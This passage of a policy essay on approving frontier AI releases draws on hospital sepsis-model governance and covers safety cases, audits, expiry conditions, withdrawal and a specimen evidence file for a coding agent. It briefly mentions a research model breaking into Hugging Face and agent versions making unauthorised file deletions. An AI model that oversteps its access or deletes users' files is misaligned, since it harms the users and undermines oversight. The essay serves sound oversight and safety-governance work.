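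Exclusions can have a similar effect, as they did when a test at Michigan left out three in ten sepsis cases. A frontier developer might discard test runs because the software crashed. If it discards 40 of 3,000 runs, and the agent would have failed all 40 but passed the rest, the failure rate is 1.3%, not zero.

Disclosing a failed safeguard in detail could help an attacker, a risk that hospitals do not face in their own disclosures. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer say publicly what evidence it is withholding and how its argument uses that evidence, then show the evidence to trusted reviewers. The developer could usually publish the number of failed tests safely.

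### When approval should end

Duke Health's draft form calls for retirement criteria before a model goes live. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for frontier models, where each audit finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools. If the model improved by more than that, the developer would have to write a new safety case. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out such safety margins, although the EU's code of practice calls for them.

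Approval of a frontier model needs more than an expiry date. A sepsis model usually loses accuracy because patients, care or software change at the hospital, where staff have a chance of noticing. A frontier model can become more dangerous overnight if someone outside the company publishes a way around its safeguards, so the developer has to watch for such events and reopen the decision when one occurs.

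It also needs to be able to withdraw the model. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts when nurses complained. A developer can pause a model on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before a model is released for download. Even for a model on the developer's servers, monitoring may reveal too little. The nurses could see that they were getting too many alerts, whereas a few biology questions from someone planning an attack might look like homework.

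### Safety cases and their critics

Buhl and colleagues want safety cases to be a key input to major decisions. The developer would write the case, an independent party would review it, and the executives or regulator would decide. The developer could choose its own methods, which is useful because methods change quickly. Because the argument is explicit, the panel could also see which claims fail if, say, a filter stops working.

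Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, though most practitioners in other industries consider them effective. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers designed them for mature systems with fairly well-understood hazards. A safety case cannot rule out a risk that nobody has identified, and a tidy argument may give the panel false confidence.

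The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support safety cases but object to writing them only when a model is nearly ready. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced the hazards throughout the design, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. They think a frontier developer should likewise start the safety case before training and let it influence the choice of data and methods. Otherwise the developer may produce what the field calls "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision already made. Barrett and colleagues also think behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes release, and would examine how the developer works as well.

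*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that writing a safety case puts researchers in the frame of arguing that a model is safe. This is a real danger, but abandoning safety cases would not remove it. Executives who want to release a model will argue for its safety anyway, and nobody outside can check their reasoning if they give it only in a meeting. It would be better to have a second team write the case against release, as Barrett and colleagues did for DeepMind's argument.

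### Outside audits and their cost

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers and want the leading ones to move soon to the second level, where auditors get more access and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. So even if governments made audits compulsory today, a dishonest developer could probably still mislead the auditors.

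Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, and to create a body that oversees the auditors. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits.

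The best objection to deep audits is security. Every outsider with access to a model's inner workings is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers on similar terms. These precautions reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it, so auditors should get deep access only when they need it to answer a specific question.

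Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. The DeepMind review took four person-months, which is tiny compared with the 20% extra computing that OpenAI already uses for monitoring. Delay is a more serious objection, because customers have to wait for a useful model and a less careful competitor may release one first.

Matching the evidence to the risk would limit cost and delay. UC Davis Health already asks whether a model is accurate enough for the risk involved. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from car safety, based on how severe a harm would be, how many situations expose people to it, and whether anyone could control it. A minor update to a writing assistant might then need only a rerun of the standard tests.

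A panel has to judge a model's risk before it has most of the evidence. OpenAI, for example, underestimated the research model that broke into Hugging Face. Panels should therefore treat a new model as high-risk until tests give them a reason not to, even though this slows some harmless releases.

### Resilience and opposition to strict rules

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad range of defences. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by repairing vulnerable software before attackers reach it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, one developer's strict approval process will not keep a dangerous ability away from criminals for long.

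*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses Epic's sepsis model as an example because it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. Testing before release will always miss some problems, so it makes sense to prepare for failures as well as look for them.

In the strongest reply, Stelling and colleagues argue that industries such as aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents, but that some AI harms could be global or irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn. Resilience also depends on warning. Network defenders need to know what a new model can do before attackers have it, and they can learn this from tests run before release. Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

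Opponents of strict regulation argue that it can do more harm than it prevents, for example by discouraging investment, as ONC said of its model-card rule. Kapoor and colleagues accept some regulation but criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. In such cases, delay can lead to more deaths. Detailed rules can also go out of date and lock in poor methods, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge.

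But voluntary promises can also go out of date, usually in ways that favour the developer. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Several also measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. A voluntary standard will also have the least effect on the least responsible companies.

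A law could require developers to produce and disclose the six kinds of evidence without dictating which tests they use or making them wait for government approval. This would avoid most of the delay and much of the risk of outdated rules. A developer could still release a model after disclosing bad results, though lawsuits and public criticism might make that expensive.

### A specimen evidence file

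The file below is for a hypothetical decision about whether to release version 3.2 of a coding agent to paying customers. The agent can browse the web and edit customers' files, and it runs on the developer's own servers. The last column shows how much of each item leading developers already have.

| Item | What the file contains | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3.2 with web access, file editing and all filters on, for paying customers only | Partly: developers describe the model, but not always the full setup |
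| Safety case | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim | Partly: OpenAI records its reasons, but full safety cases are rare |
| Case against release | A second team's strongest objections, with the developer's answers | Not a standard item |
| Pass marks | Dated before testing: no unauthorised deletions in 3,000 realistic tasks | Partly: developers have capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found that limits on acceptable risk often had no measurable conditions |
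| Results | No deletions in 3,000 tasks, so a rate below about 1 in 1,000 for similar tasks | Partly: system cards summarise results |
| Failed and excluded tests | Version 3.1 failed with four deletions; 12 extra runs of version 3.2 crashed, and counting them as failures gives a rate of 0.4% | Not a standard item |
| Outside check | Evaluators reran 300 tasks, added 200 of their own and can publish their report | Partly: outsiders test some models before release, and their freedom to publish varies |
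| Advisers' views | The safety group's recommendation and any dissent | Yes at OpenAI, but not in public |
| Expiry | After six months, or at once after retraining, a new tool or a published way around the filters | Partly: OpenAI records conditions that might undermine its reasoning |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | A named official can return customers to version 3.0 within an hour, and staff have rehearsed this | Partly: developers monitor use, but rehearsed withdrawal plans are not a standard item |

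If customers give this agent 100,000 tasks a day, the test results don't rule out up to 100 unwanted deletions a day. The panel might accept that for customers who keep backups, but not for a hospital's patient records. It could also ask the developer to add a lock, outside the agent's control, that blocks any deletion until the customer confirms it. Adding the lock would take far less time than running another three million tests, and it would protect customers even if the agent behaved worse in real use than in testing.
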